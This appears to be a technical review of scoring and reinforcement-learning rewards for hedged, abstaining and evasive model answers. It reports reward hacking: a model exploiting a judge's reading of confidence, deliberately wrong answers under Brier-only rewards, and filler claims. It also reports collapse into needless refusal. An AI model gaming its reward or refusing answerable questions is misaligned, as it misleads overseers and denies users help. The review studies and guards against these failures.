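Answers C and D get the same scores as they would without the hedge. If D lost less than a plain "1953" while C still earned the full point, a model would raise its score by adding "I think" to every answer. A separate calibration score, such as the Brier score, takes the hedge into account.

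E gets half a point under the sliding scale for coarser answers, and F scores zero. A longer abstention that explained what the model does know might help the user more, but extra credit for it would encourage padding.

Suppose a judge gives an answer that includes the right year one point divided by the number of years listed, and deducts a full point if the right year is missing. If a model's three best candidates have chances of 80%, 10% and 5%, it would average 0.6 points by naming the best one and 0.27 by listing all three. If the chances were 40%, 30% and 20%, it would average −0.2 with one year and 0.2 with the list. The model therefore scores better by naming one year when it has a clear favourite and listing candidates when it doesn't, which is also what a user would want. The judge has to limit the length of lists, because a list of ten years could earn 0.1 points at very little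 risk.

This rule gives H less credit than E, although H covers fewer years. A developer who finds that odd could treat consecutive years as a range, give H the same half point as E, and apply the division only to lists of names.

G should score below F, which is more useful to the user. How far below is a matter of dispute.

### Tests that need only one answer

A judge can test whether an answer excludes any possibility by taking a few plausible years, such as 1938, 1948, 1953 and 1963, and deciding whether the answer counts against each one. E counts against three of them, C counts only weakly against the same three, and F, G and the remark about jazz musicians count against none. This test needs no reference answer. In a finer version, based on work by Band and colleagues, a reader gives probabilities with and without the answer. If the probabilities are the same, the answer added no information.

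The possibilities an answer excludes have to be plausible to someone who has read only the question. Otherwise "in the twentieth century" would pass because it excludes 1848.

F and G both fail this test, so the judge needs another one to separate them: whether the answer states what the model doesn't know. F states that the model doesn't know the year. G only warns that dates need care, so a reader can't tell whether the model knows the year. F gives no reason for not knowing, but the judge shouldn't require one, because a model often has no reason beyond failing to recall the fact and might invent one to satisfy the judge.

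If an answer gives a reason, the judge can check whether that reason would also fit a different question. G's reason would fit hundreds of questions, while "The interview and the awards profile give different years" fits only this one. The judge should apply this check only to reasons, since a plain "I don't know" also fits every question. The judge can also check whether the reason is true. "No records of the studio survive" would be false, for example, since Leonard gave the year in an interview.

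Neither test shows whether the caution was justified. "I don't know" reads the same whether the model has never come across Leonard or could have given the right year. An evaluator needs more answers to tell these cases apart.

### Tests that need many answers

One such test measures whether a model hedges the answers it gets wrong. Suppose models X and Y each answer 200 questions, get 120 right and hedge 80 of their answers.

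| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a hedge | 24 of 120 (20%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 56 of 80 (70%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy of unhedged answers | 80% | 60% |

X's hedges tell the user which answers to check, while Y's are decoration.

An evaluator should compare the two rates in the first two rows rather than just check whether most hedges fall on wrong answers. Suppose a strong model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and hedges 40 of its 50 wrong answers and 60 of its right ones. Most of its hedges are on right answers, but they are well placed because it hedges 80% of its wrong answers and only 6% of its right ones. A weak model that is wrong 80% of the time and hedges at random would put 80% of its hedges on wrong answers.

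The other test is whether the model can correctly answer the questions it declined. The evaluator asks each one again several times, with an instruction to give a best guess. For example, if the model declined 100 questions, it might make ten attempts at each.

| Right attempts out of ten | Questions | Right attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 to 7 | 20 | 100 |
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 90 |

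The model was right in 240 of 1,000 attempts, or 24%. The confidence threshold was 0.5, so if the model had to treat all 100 questions alike, abstaining was better than answering. But it was right 90% of the time on the ten questions in the last row, so those abstentions look needless. A single attempt at each question would have given roughly the same average but would not have identified these ten.

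Whether an abstention is needless depends on the confidence threshold. At 0.95, even those ten abstentions would be justified. A model can also do well on ten attempts by luck. If it has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, it will get at least eight out of ten attempts right about 5% of the time. Yes-or-no questions are unsuitable because a model that knows nothing will get about half of them right by guessing.

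### How CalibraRL estimates needless abstention

In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar test into reinforcement learning. They first sampled more responses to questions on which the small model Llama3-8B-Instruct had abstained. When the model answered, it was mostly wrong on many of these questions, but it was right more than half the time on some and nearly always right on a few. Some of its abstentions were therefore probably unnecessary.

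During training, the model writes 32 responses to each question. The method sets the abstentions aside and counts the right and wrong answers among the rest. From these counts it estimates q, the probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below 0.5. Every abstention on the question then earns

0.5 × (2q − 1)

To estimate q, the method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the counts. With C right and W wrong answers, this gives a Beta distribution with parameters C + 1 and W + 1, and q is the probability that accuracy is below 0.5. The table shows q for some cases.

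| Right | Wrong | q | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A single right answer changes the reward for abstaining less than seven right answers out of eight do, because it is weaker evidence. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, apart from an adjustment for the model's confidence. Without that adjustment, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + reward for abstaining) / 2. This threshold is about 0.74 on a question the model usually gets wrong and 0.26 on one it usually gets right.

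The last row shows a gap in the method. If the model abstains in all 32 responses, every response receives the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Training would therefore not correct a model that could answer correctly but always abstains.

Zhang and colleagues compared CalibraRL with TruthRL, an earlier method that gives every abstention a reward of 0. They report precision (the share of responses, including abstentions, that aren't wrong) and right answers minus wrong ones. The shares in the table follow from those two figures, averaged over three benchmarks.

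| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, TruthRL | 42% | 20% | 37% |
| Llama3-8B, CalibraRL | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 38% | 23% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL | 40% | 19% | 41% |

Qwen gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Llama gave fewer of each, and the difference between its right and wrong answers stayed at about 22 points. When the researchers kept the rest of CalibraRL but fixed Llama's reward for abstaining at 0, it abstained less (46%) and got slightly more questions right (38%). So a reward meant partly to discourage needless abstention led Llama to abstain more overall. This doesn't prove that the extra abstentions were needless, because none of the paper's main measures counts those directly.

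CalibraRL also doesn't deal with evasive wording. Its prompt tells the model to reply exactly "I don't know" when it isn't confident, and responses can't exceed 16 tokens (words or parts of words), so the model has little room to write anything like G.

### Scoring truth and substance separately

Developers noticed early on that a model could avoid making false statements by giving little or no information. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, defines a truthful answer as one that doesn't assert anything false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by this definition, so the benchmark also scores how informative answers are.

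In the earlier example, model A got 60 questions right and 40 wrong, while model B got 45 right, got 10 wrong and abstained on 45. A is truthful on 60% of questions and B on 90%. If an answer has to be both truthful and informative, A scores 60% and B 45%. This combined score equals accuracy here, so it rewards guessing, while truthfulness alone rewards abstaining. Reporting both scores shows how a model got its result. But F and G would probably both be rated truthful and uninformative, so the two scores don't distinguish an honest abstention from an evasive answer.

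*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter approach to long answers about documents. Judges first decide whether a response addresses the user's request well enough to be eligible. In one example, the user asks for a summary of the main reasons a company's third-quarter revenue fell. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" agrees with the document but gives no reasons, so it is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, just as a response with a false claim would. This is fair here because the document contains the answer, so the model has no lack of knowledge to admit.

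The judges were poor at spotting such responses, however. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on 450 labelled examples.

| Judge | Ineligible responses missed | Eligible responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 5% |

(The paper doesn't spell out which label its error rates treat as positive. This reading fits the small number of responses that the benchmark disqualified.)

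The benchmark disqualifies a response only if all three judges find it ineligible. On the test examples, this rule could have caught at most 19% of the ineligible responses, because GPT-4o caught no more than that. Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst responses and keep the benchmark focused on whether the document supports the response. Even so, the check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

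The version of the benchmark in Cheng and colleagues' leaderboard uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The paper reports how well they detect unsupported claims but not how well they detect evasive responses. A developer who copies the eligibility check should therefore measure how many evasive answers the judge misses before relying on it.

### Questions that have no good answer

Declining to answer is sometimes the right response, however much the model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that test whether models decline when they should. They include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations or outdated information. For example, "Why did Leonard close his Greenwich Village studio in 1947?" has a false premise if he opened the studio in 1948.

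Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were little better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models get much of their training. Ravikumar points out that the size of this effect is uncertain because the average comes from only two pairs of models.

Reflection found a similar pattern when it varied how long Beam reasoned before answering. Of the test questions that Beam declined at low effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards, so training can reduce the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable but still answer unsolvable ones, which is the opposite fault to needless abstention.

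Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as refusing to answer definitively. Read literally, this also covers G, so a judge that used the definition alone could pass an evasive answer. The best response to the question about 1947 points out that the studio hadn't opened yet. A judge should look for that correction and give less credit to a bare "I don't know", which leaves the user with the false premise. A developer should also include similar questions that have answers, because a test with only unanswerable ones would favour a model that always declined.

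### When a clarifying question is evasive

Evaluations disagree about clarifying questions because they cover different situations. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health conversations, has seven themes, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks. One is whether a model notices that key information is missing and asks for the most useful details. Another is whether it hedges appropriately when information is incomplete or medical knowledge is uncertain. One HealthBench subset has 3,671 examples and 34 standard criteria that several physicians validated.

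A judge should reward hedging only when it is appropriate. A judge told only to reward caution would pass an evasive medical answer such as "Everyone is different, so ask your doctor". Grading the hedge requires knowing whether the doubt comes from a gap in medical knowledge, comes from a missing detail about the patient, or has no basis. Criteria that physicians have checked can provide that information.

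Reflection had the opposite problem with Beam. It trained the model on tasks in which a simulated user withheld some details, so Beam had to ask for them. Beam then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, so Reflection added two graders to its helpfulness reward. One checks for unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and self-validation. The other checks for withheld content, including needless clarifying questions.

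Reflection weighted each flag by how often it agreed with human labels, so an unreliable flag would lower the reward only a little. Each grader produces a factor that multiplies the preference reward. For example, if the factor for withheld content were 0.5, a response with a reward of 0.8 would end up with 0.4. Reflection reports that the penalties reduced both follow-up questions and clarifications.

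A judge can reconcile the two approaches by checking whether the user's reply could change the answer. If a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, the dose may depend on the child's weight, so the model needs to ask about it. The year Leonard opened his studio doesn't depend on whether he owned or rented it, so asking about that only delays the answer. In borderline cases, the model can answer under the most likely reading and then ask, so the user has a usable answer immediately.

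### Abstention, error or something in between

Developers still have to decide how many points G should lose. One argument for treating it as an abstention is that it contains no false date, so it won't lead anyone to print the wrong year. This rule is also easy to apply, since the judge doesn't have to infer why the model answered that way.

But equal scores don't train a model to choose F over G. If training also includes a helpfulness reward, that reward will break the tie, probably in favour of G. The model would then learn to sound scholarly whenever it lacked an answer. Users may also conclude that historians disagree about the date when the model has only failed to recall it.

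The case for treating G as an error is that the user asked for a year and got neither a year nor a plain admission of not knowing. Grading G this way gives a model no reason to evade, because even a wild guess might earn a point. But a model that hasn't yet learned to abstain may then replace its evasive answers with guesses, and B, with its wrong year and invented address, is worse for the user than G.

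Treating G as an error also makes the judge's mistakes more serious. Suppose the judge mistakes 10% of honest abstentions for evasive answers, perhaps because they include an explanation. This rate is realistic, since the judges in FACTS Grounding wrongly flagged 5% to 16% of eligible responses. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one −1, these mistakes lower the average score for an honest abstention, which in turn lowers the confidence threshold above which a model scores better by answering.

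| Treatment of G | Score for G | Average score for an honest abstention | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an abstention | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| In between | −0.25 | −0.025 | 0.49 |
| As an error | −1 | −0.1 | 0.45 |

A score in between ranks the answers as a user would, with F above G and G above B. A small penalty is enough if factual reliability is the only reward. If a helpfulness reward gives G 0.1 points more than F, the penalty has to be larger than 0.1 for F to score higher. The main objection is that −0.25 is arbitrary. The penalty also works only if the judge reliably distinguishes F from G.

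A small penalty for evasive answers is best when a model answers from memory, because the model may not know the answer and the judge will make mistakes. The stricter rule in FACTS Grounding is more suitable when the answer is in a document that the user supplied. In both cases, developers should record evasive answers under a separate label so that anyone who prefers a different penalty can recalculate the scores without running the judge again.

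## What models learn when the judge's score is the reward

On a benchmark, the half point a judge gives for "I don't know" affects only where a model ranks. In reinforcement learning, it changes how often the model says "I don't know". Most of the methods in this section use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. GRPO compares the judge's score for each answer with its scores for a whole group of answers to the same question:

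advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, and the model responds to the question about Leonard's studio four times. If one response is right, one is an abstention and two are wrong, the average is 0.375. The abstention scores above average, so the model will abstain more often on questions like this. If three are right and one is an abstention, the average is 0.875 and the model will abstain less often. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

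A benchmark can miss a fault in the judge because it tests the judge only on answers that existing models give. Suppose a judge wrongly gives full marks to empty answers. If no model on the benchmark returns an empty answer, nobody will notice. A model in training makes many more attempts (over 100 million in four weeks for Beam, according to Reflection). If a few are empty, they earn full marks, and the model starts to write more of them.

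Reflection tried to predict which habits would spread in this way. If a share s of the model's answers show some habit, and those answers score g standard deviations above the alternatives, then the log-odds of the habit change at a rate proportional to

g × s × (1 − s)

A habit that never occurs can't spread, however much reward it would earn. One that occurs in 1% of answers spreads at about 4% of the speed of one that occurs in half of them, so a fault can go unnoticed for a long time and then quickly become common. Reflection estimated g and s from a few dozen scored groups before training began, and could predict whether a given reward would make a bad habit more or less common. A related formula predicted how much each part of the reward would rise, and its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs.

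### Rewards that depend on wording

*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on the reasoning model of the same name, describes a reward with five levels. A judge compares each response with a reference answer that Microsoft AI prepared in advance with the help of search. It rates the response for factuality and confidence, then labels it as confident and correct, unconfident and correct, not attempted, unconfident and incorrect, or confident and incorrect. Confident correct answers receive the highest reward, and confident incorrect answers receive the largest penalty. Abstentions are neutral. Hedged correct answers receive less than confident ones, to discourage the model from hedging everything. The description gives no exact point values.

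In principle, five levels can teach a model when to hedge. These point values are invented for illustration.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 1 | −1 |
| Hedged answer | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 |

A model that maximised its expected score would state the year plainly if its chance of being right was above 60%, hedge if the chance was between a third and 60%, and abstain if it was lower, which is roughly what users would want.

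The weakness is that the judge has to infer the model's confidence from its wording. Belem and colleagues found that a statement's truth affects how much confidence language models read into it. If a judge has this bias, an ambiguous phrase such as "the year usually given is 1948" may count as confident when the year is right and as hedged when it is wrong. Under the scoring above, such an answer earns 1 point if right and loses 0.25 if wrong. It therefore never scores worse than a clearly confident or clearly hedged answer, and on average scores better than abstaining whenever the model has more than a 20% chance of being right. A model in training could learn to phrase every guess this way.

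Reflection used a reward with the same five levels but dropped it because the judge inferred confidence from phrasing and Beam learned to exploit this. The paper doesn't describe the exploits, but its tightened prompt penalises multiple answers and empty answers, which suggests that Beam had tried both. The new reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. A hedged answer counts as an abstention, so "I think it was 1948" earns 0.5 whether or not 1948 is correct. The judge no longer has to estimate degrees of confidence, but it still has to recognise a hedge.

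This reward can't teach Beam to hedge well. A hedged guess gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so Beam has no incentive to choose the more likely year. It also has no incentive to say a plain "I don't know" instead of making a hedged guess. Reflection accepted this limitation because it wanted Beam to keep giving tentative answers on other tasks.

Besides changing the points, Reflection fine-tuned Beam on a set of examples that was about two thirds abstentions and one third correct answers. Beam rarely abstained at first, and training can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives. The examples came from an earlier version of Beam because they had to match what Beam itself knew. For reinforcement learning, Reflection sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions on which all 16 earned the same reward. It also made sure that the harder questions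 had at least one abstention among the 16.

After this training, Beam gave fewer wrong answers to held-out questions. It didn't learn new facts, and its accuracy on questions whose answers it already knew stayed about the same. Its abstentions also became more stable: the share that turned into wrong answers at high reasoning effort fell from 41% to 12%. One of Reflection's charts uses 117 held-out questions. If the comparison of reasoning efforts used the same set, the two percentages come from a few dozen abstentions at most.

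Microsoft AI doesn't report the same exploit, so five levels may work with a better judge or different point values. But for writing style, it found that judges with three grades (0, 1 and 2) worked better than more finely graded ones and were harder for the model to exploit. Reflection still uses five levels to regrade samples of Beam's training answers. That is safe because the regrade doesn't affect the reward, so Beam can't learn to exploit it.

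How a developer combines the factual reward with other rewards also affects what the model learns. Microsoft AI sometimes ranks its rewards, so that a less important one counts only when every answer in the group ties on the more important one. If a developer ranked factual reliability above helpfulness in this way, the helpfulness reward could still break a tie between "I don't know" and an evasive answer, so those two answers need different factual scores.

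### Rewards for calibration alone

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. But the model also chooses the answer and can choose one that is certain to be wrong. As a reward, the Brier score is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. The table compares three strategies.

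| Strategy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Best guess, 60% likely to be right, stated at 60% | −0.24 |
| Best guess, 95% likely to be right, stated at 95% | −0.0475 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, such as "1853", stated at 0% | 0 |

The highest possible reward is zero, and a right answer earns it only if the model states 100% confidence. On any question where the model has any doubt, it therefore does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. This can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes.

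Tan and colleagues tested this by training the small model Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath) and on HotpotQA, whose questions come with passages to read. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two passages at random, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The table shows percent accuracy on medium-difficulty questions after training, except for the original HotpotQA, which has only one difficulty level.

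| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, modified | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 65.7 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + Brier score | 74.8 | 38.0 | 41.8 | 65.0 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier score | 75.2 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 65.1 |

When the Brier score was the only reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset, even on easy BigMath problems that the model could otherwise solve 95% of the time. The logarithmic score had the same effect.

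The reward in the third row comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a point for a correct answer:

reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong

If the chance of being right is p and the model states c = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence still earns 0, but a guess with a 10% chance of being right now earns 0.01 on average. The expected reward rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely and stating its actual confidence in it.

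The balance between the two terms is important. If the developer multiplies the Brier term by k, the expected reward for an honest answer is p − kp(1 − p), which is above zero only when

p > 1 − 1/k

For k = 1, every answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. For k = 2, the model does better by giving up whenever its chance is below 50%. In the last row of the table, this incentive made no difference on BigMath, nearly halved accuracy on the modified HotpotQA and reduced accuracy on DeepMath to zero. The formula doesn't explain why the model gave up on every DeepMath problem, since it could presumably solve some of them reliably. It may have started giving up early in training and then produced too few right answers to recover.

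Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but whether it is depends on what the model writes when it gives up. One of their models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. They count that as wrong, though for a user it is an honest abstention. If it is treated as an abstention, a reward with k = 2 amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. But a false date, such as "1853", gets the same reward when given with confidence 0, and a user will see only the date if the application hides the confidence. A developer who wants abstentions should therefore give them their own label.

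Damani and colleagues' reward would need other changes if the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, because the logarithmic score's penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. If a correct answer earns one point, a model would do better by giving up whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. Tan and colleagues found no sign of this behavior after reducing the weight of the logarithmic term to about 0.19.

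Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from their modified version of HotpotQA and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
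| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness + Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model that learned from correctness alone was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.37, as we would expect if it nearly always claimed to be certain. Adding the Brier term almost removed this gap and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar datasets, the gap was still 21 points, so a developer can't assume that calibration learned on one kind of question will carry over to another.

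This approach has worked less well for long answers. Liu and Wang found that a single reward for factuality and calibration led their model to give every claim high confidence. The formula doesn't reward this, so the problem must lie in the training. Two biographies of the same person contain different claims, and the difference in their rewards depends mostly on which claims the model happened to make, which makes any difference due to calibration hard to detect.

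Liu and Wang therefore train calibration and accuracy separately. They first train the model on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidence scores, so that it learns to prefer the better calibrated answer. They then reward accurate claims, but don't update the model on the words and numbers that express confidence.

### Rewards for supported claims

A developer who wants accurate long answers can reward a model for claims that a search supports. The simplest such reward, precision, favours short answers. Meta's *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore combines three terms. If an answer has T claims and the search supports F of them,

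reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards detail, but its logarithm makes each further claim add less than the one before. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful while the model learns to be accurate. The developer sets the weights λ and μ.

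For the short biography with 10 true claims, the first term is 0.909 and the logarithm is 2.40. For the long one, with 25 true claims out of 30, they are 0.806 and 3.26. If B is the same for both, the long biography scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.12, despite its five false claims. Even with λ = 0, the reward slightly favours longer answers because of the extra 1 in the denominator. A perfect answer scores 0.5 with one claim and 0.97 with 30.

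The first two terms don't depend on whether a claim answers the question. Suppose a biography of Leonard has ten claims, six of them supported. Its first term is 6/11, or 0.55. If the model adds five true statements about the history of Greenwich Village, the first term rises to 11/16, or 0.69, and the detail term rises too. Amatya and colleagues call such true but irrelevant statements filler claims. When they reproduced Meta's method, they found filler in 36% of its biographies, and the average reward rose with the number of filler claims. The relevance term was too weak to prevent this.

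Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, but their results don't show that the reward caused the filler. Every method that wrote long answers produced filler, in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies. The model trained with Meta's reward had the smallest share, 36%, or tied for it. Their reproduction also used only 400 training steps, a tenth of Meta's, and the reward hardly rose. The experiment does establish that filler earns reward. A model trained for as long as Meta's might learn to produce more of it, or the relevance term might limit it.

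Liu and Wang set a minimum standard for relevance instead of adding a bonus. In their system, CURE, an answer earns −1 if it scores below the minimum for relevance, verifiability or consistency with the model's own reasoning. An answer that passes earns 0.4 for each correct claim and loses 0.6 for each incorrect one. Including a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being right, which applies the threshold rule to each claim separately. A true statement about Greenwich Village may still earn 0.4, but adding enough of them could push the answer below the minimum for relevance, and it would then earn −1.

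This makes the result depend heavily on the relevance judge. In the human check by Amatya and colleagues, a language model that filtered claims for relevance was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. If one claim were enough to fail an answer, a judge with that error rate would often fail good answers. CURE gives each answer an overall score, which should make it less sensitive to such mistakes. On biographies, 65.9% of CURE's claims were correct, against 47.1% for a model that Liu and Wang tested with Meta's method. CURE also differs in other ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to the relevance rule.

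Some rewards fail because developers apply them to answers they weren't designed for. FAITH, the method that produced one-word biographies, trains on short reference answers and uses a reward model that accepts any answer the reference contains, so one word is often enough.

### Rewards for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards for short factual answers. The binary reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-level reward is the same except that an abstention earns 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5. If a group of sampled responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward gives them all −1, and the model learns nothing from that group. Under the three-level reward, the abstentions score above the group's average, so training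 reinforces them.

The table shows averages over four benchmarks for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent. In the rows marked "with documents", the model also received retrieved text. The abstention column is 100 minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| No documents, binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
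| No documents, three-level reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| With documents, before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| With documents, binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| With documents, three-level reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The binary reward eliminated abstention and gave the highest accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it. With documents, it produced 7.8 more right answers per 100 questions than the three-level reward, but also 28.9 more wrong ones. Without documents, it produced 5.7 more right answers and 42.8 more wrong ones. The extra attempts therefore succeeded about 21% of the time with documents and 12% without, far below the threshold of 50%.

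As training went on, the model learned to abstain less in groups with at least one right answer and more in groups with none. Developers would want this behaviour, but the paper's main scores can't show how many of the remaining abstentions were unnecessary.

A larger reward for abstaining can make a model refuse nearly everything. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error. Answering therefore scores better on average than declining only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. A small model's chance is much lower on most obscure questions, while declining always earns 1 point. All of their runs that used the published learning rate or skipped the preliminary supervised stage ended in refusals, but runs that changed the learning rate and included that stage did not. The version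 that KnowRL's developers released still declines most SimpleQA questions, and its published score rises partly because refusals aren't counted.

TruthRL and Beam each use a single fixed threshold, but a user might want 0.3 for trivia and 0.9 for a legal question. The obvious approach is to state the threshold t in the prompt and vary the penalty for errors accordingly. Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier method of this kind, failed because the model behaved the same at every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to the formula for the advantage.

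Suppose half of a group's answers are wrong and the other half are abstentions, which earn 0.

| Threshold | Reward for a wrong answer | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher threshold, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The same happens in every group with only two kinds of outcome. Groups that contain all three outcomes (right answers, wrong answers and abstentions) would preserve some of the difference, but they are rare and become rarer during training.

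He and colleagues therefore leave out the division. The advantages in the example are then 0.5 and 4.5, so the penalty has its intended effect. But questions with high thresholds then dominate training and make it unstable. To control this, He and colleagues multiply all rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b and raise b gradually from 0 to 1. Scaling every reward for a question by the same factor doesn't change whether answering has a higher expected reward than not answering, so the threshold is still t.

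They confirmed both parts of the explanation. The model again ignored the threshold when they restored the division, and it also failed to distinguish between thresholds when they fixed b at 1 from the start. Fixing b at 1 gives rewards of 1 − t, 0 and −t. Terven and colleagues used the same rewards, which may help explain why their model barely responded to the threshold.

With the full method, Qwen3-4B abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A TruthRL model and one trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly changed as the threshold rose. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, raising the threshold from a low level removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones.

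The average combines very different results for mathematics and factual recall. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, the model met every threshold tested. On SimpleQA Verified, it could answer only about 5% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted was on average 38 percentage points below the requested level. It would have scored higher by never answering. A model with 30 billion parameters had a similar shortfall of 37 points.

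The training data may be partly responsible. He and colleagues used mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions with passages, which gave the model practice in recognizing a failed proof or a missing passage, but little in recognizing that it had never learned a fact. Beam's training used questions it had to answer from memory. To make a model respect a threshold on questions like the one about Leonard's studio, developers should probably train it on many such questions, including some it can answer and some it can't.

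## How to test the judge itself

A model in training learns to exploit its judge's mistakes, so developers should look for those mistakes before training starts. The basic test is to have people label a set of answers and compare their labels with the judge's. The judge and the people must follow the same rules, for example on whether "I think it was 1948" counts as an attempt to answer.

### Labelled answers in four styles

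The test set should include plain, hedged, abstaining and evasive answers. A random sample from one model may contain too few of some kinds, so the developer may have to collect more from other models or write them.

| Style | What people decide | What to report about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Right or wrong | Share of right answers it accepts, and of wrong ones it rejects |
| Hedged | Right or wrong, apart from the hedge | The same two shares |
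| Abstaining | Whether the answer plainly says the model doesn't know | Share it labels as abstentions, and its labels for the rest |
| Evasive | Whether the answer avoids both a claim and an admission | Share it labels as evasive, and its labels for the rest |

People find some styles harder to label than others. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, which introduced EMBER, annotator agreement was 0.786 on plain answers and 0.676 on hedged ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both figures are respectable, but several people should label each hedged answer.

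### Matched pairs

Real models tend to hedge on harder questions, so if a judge does worse on their hedged answers, the hedging may not be the cause. Matched pairs avoid this problem because the two answers differ in only one way.

| Change | First version | Second version | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | "1948." | "I think it was 1948, but I'm not certain." | Keep the same verdict on the year |
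| One fact | "1948." | "1953." | Change from correct to incorrect |
| One fact, both hedged | "I think it was 1948." | "I think it was 1953." | Change from correct to incorrect |
| Added detail | "1948." | "1948, at 41 Perry Street." | Keep the verdict on the year and flag the address |
| Abstaining to evasive | "I don't know." | "Accounts of his early career differ." | Change from abstention to evasive |

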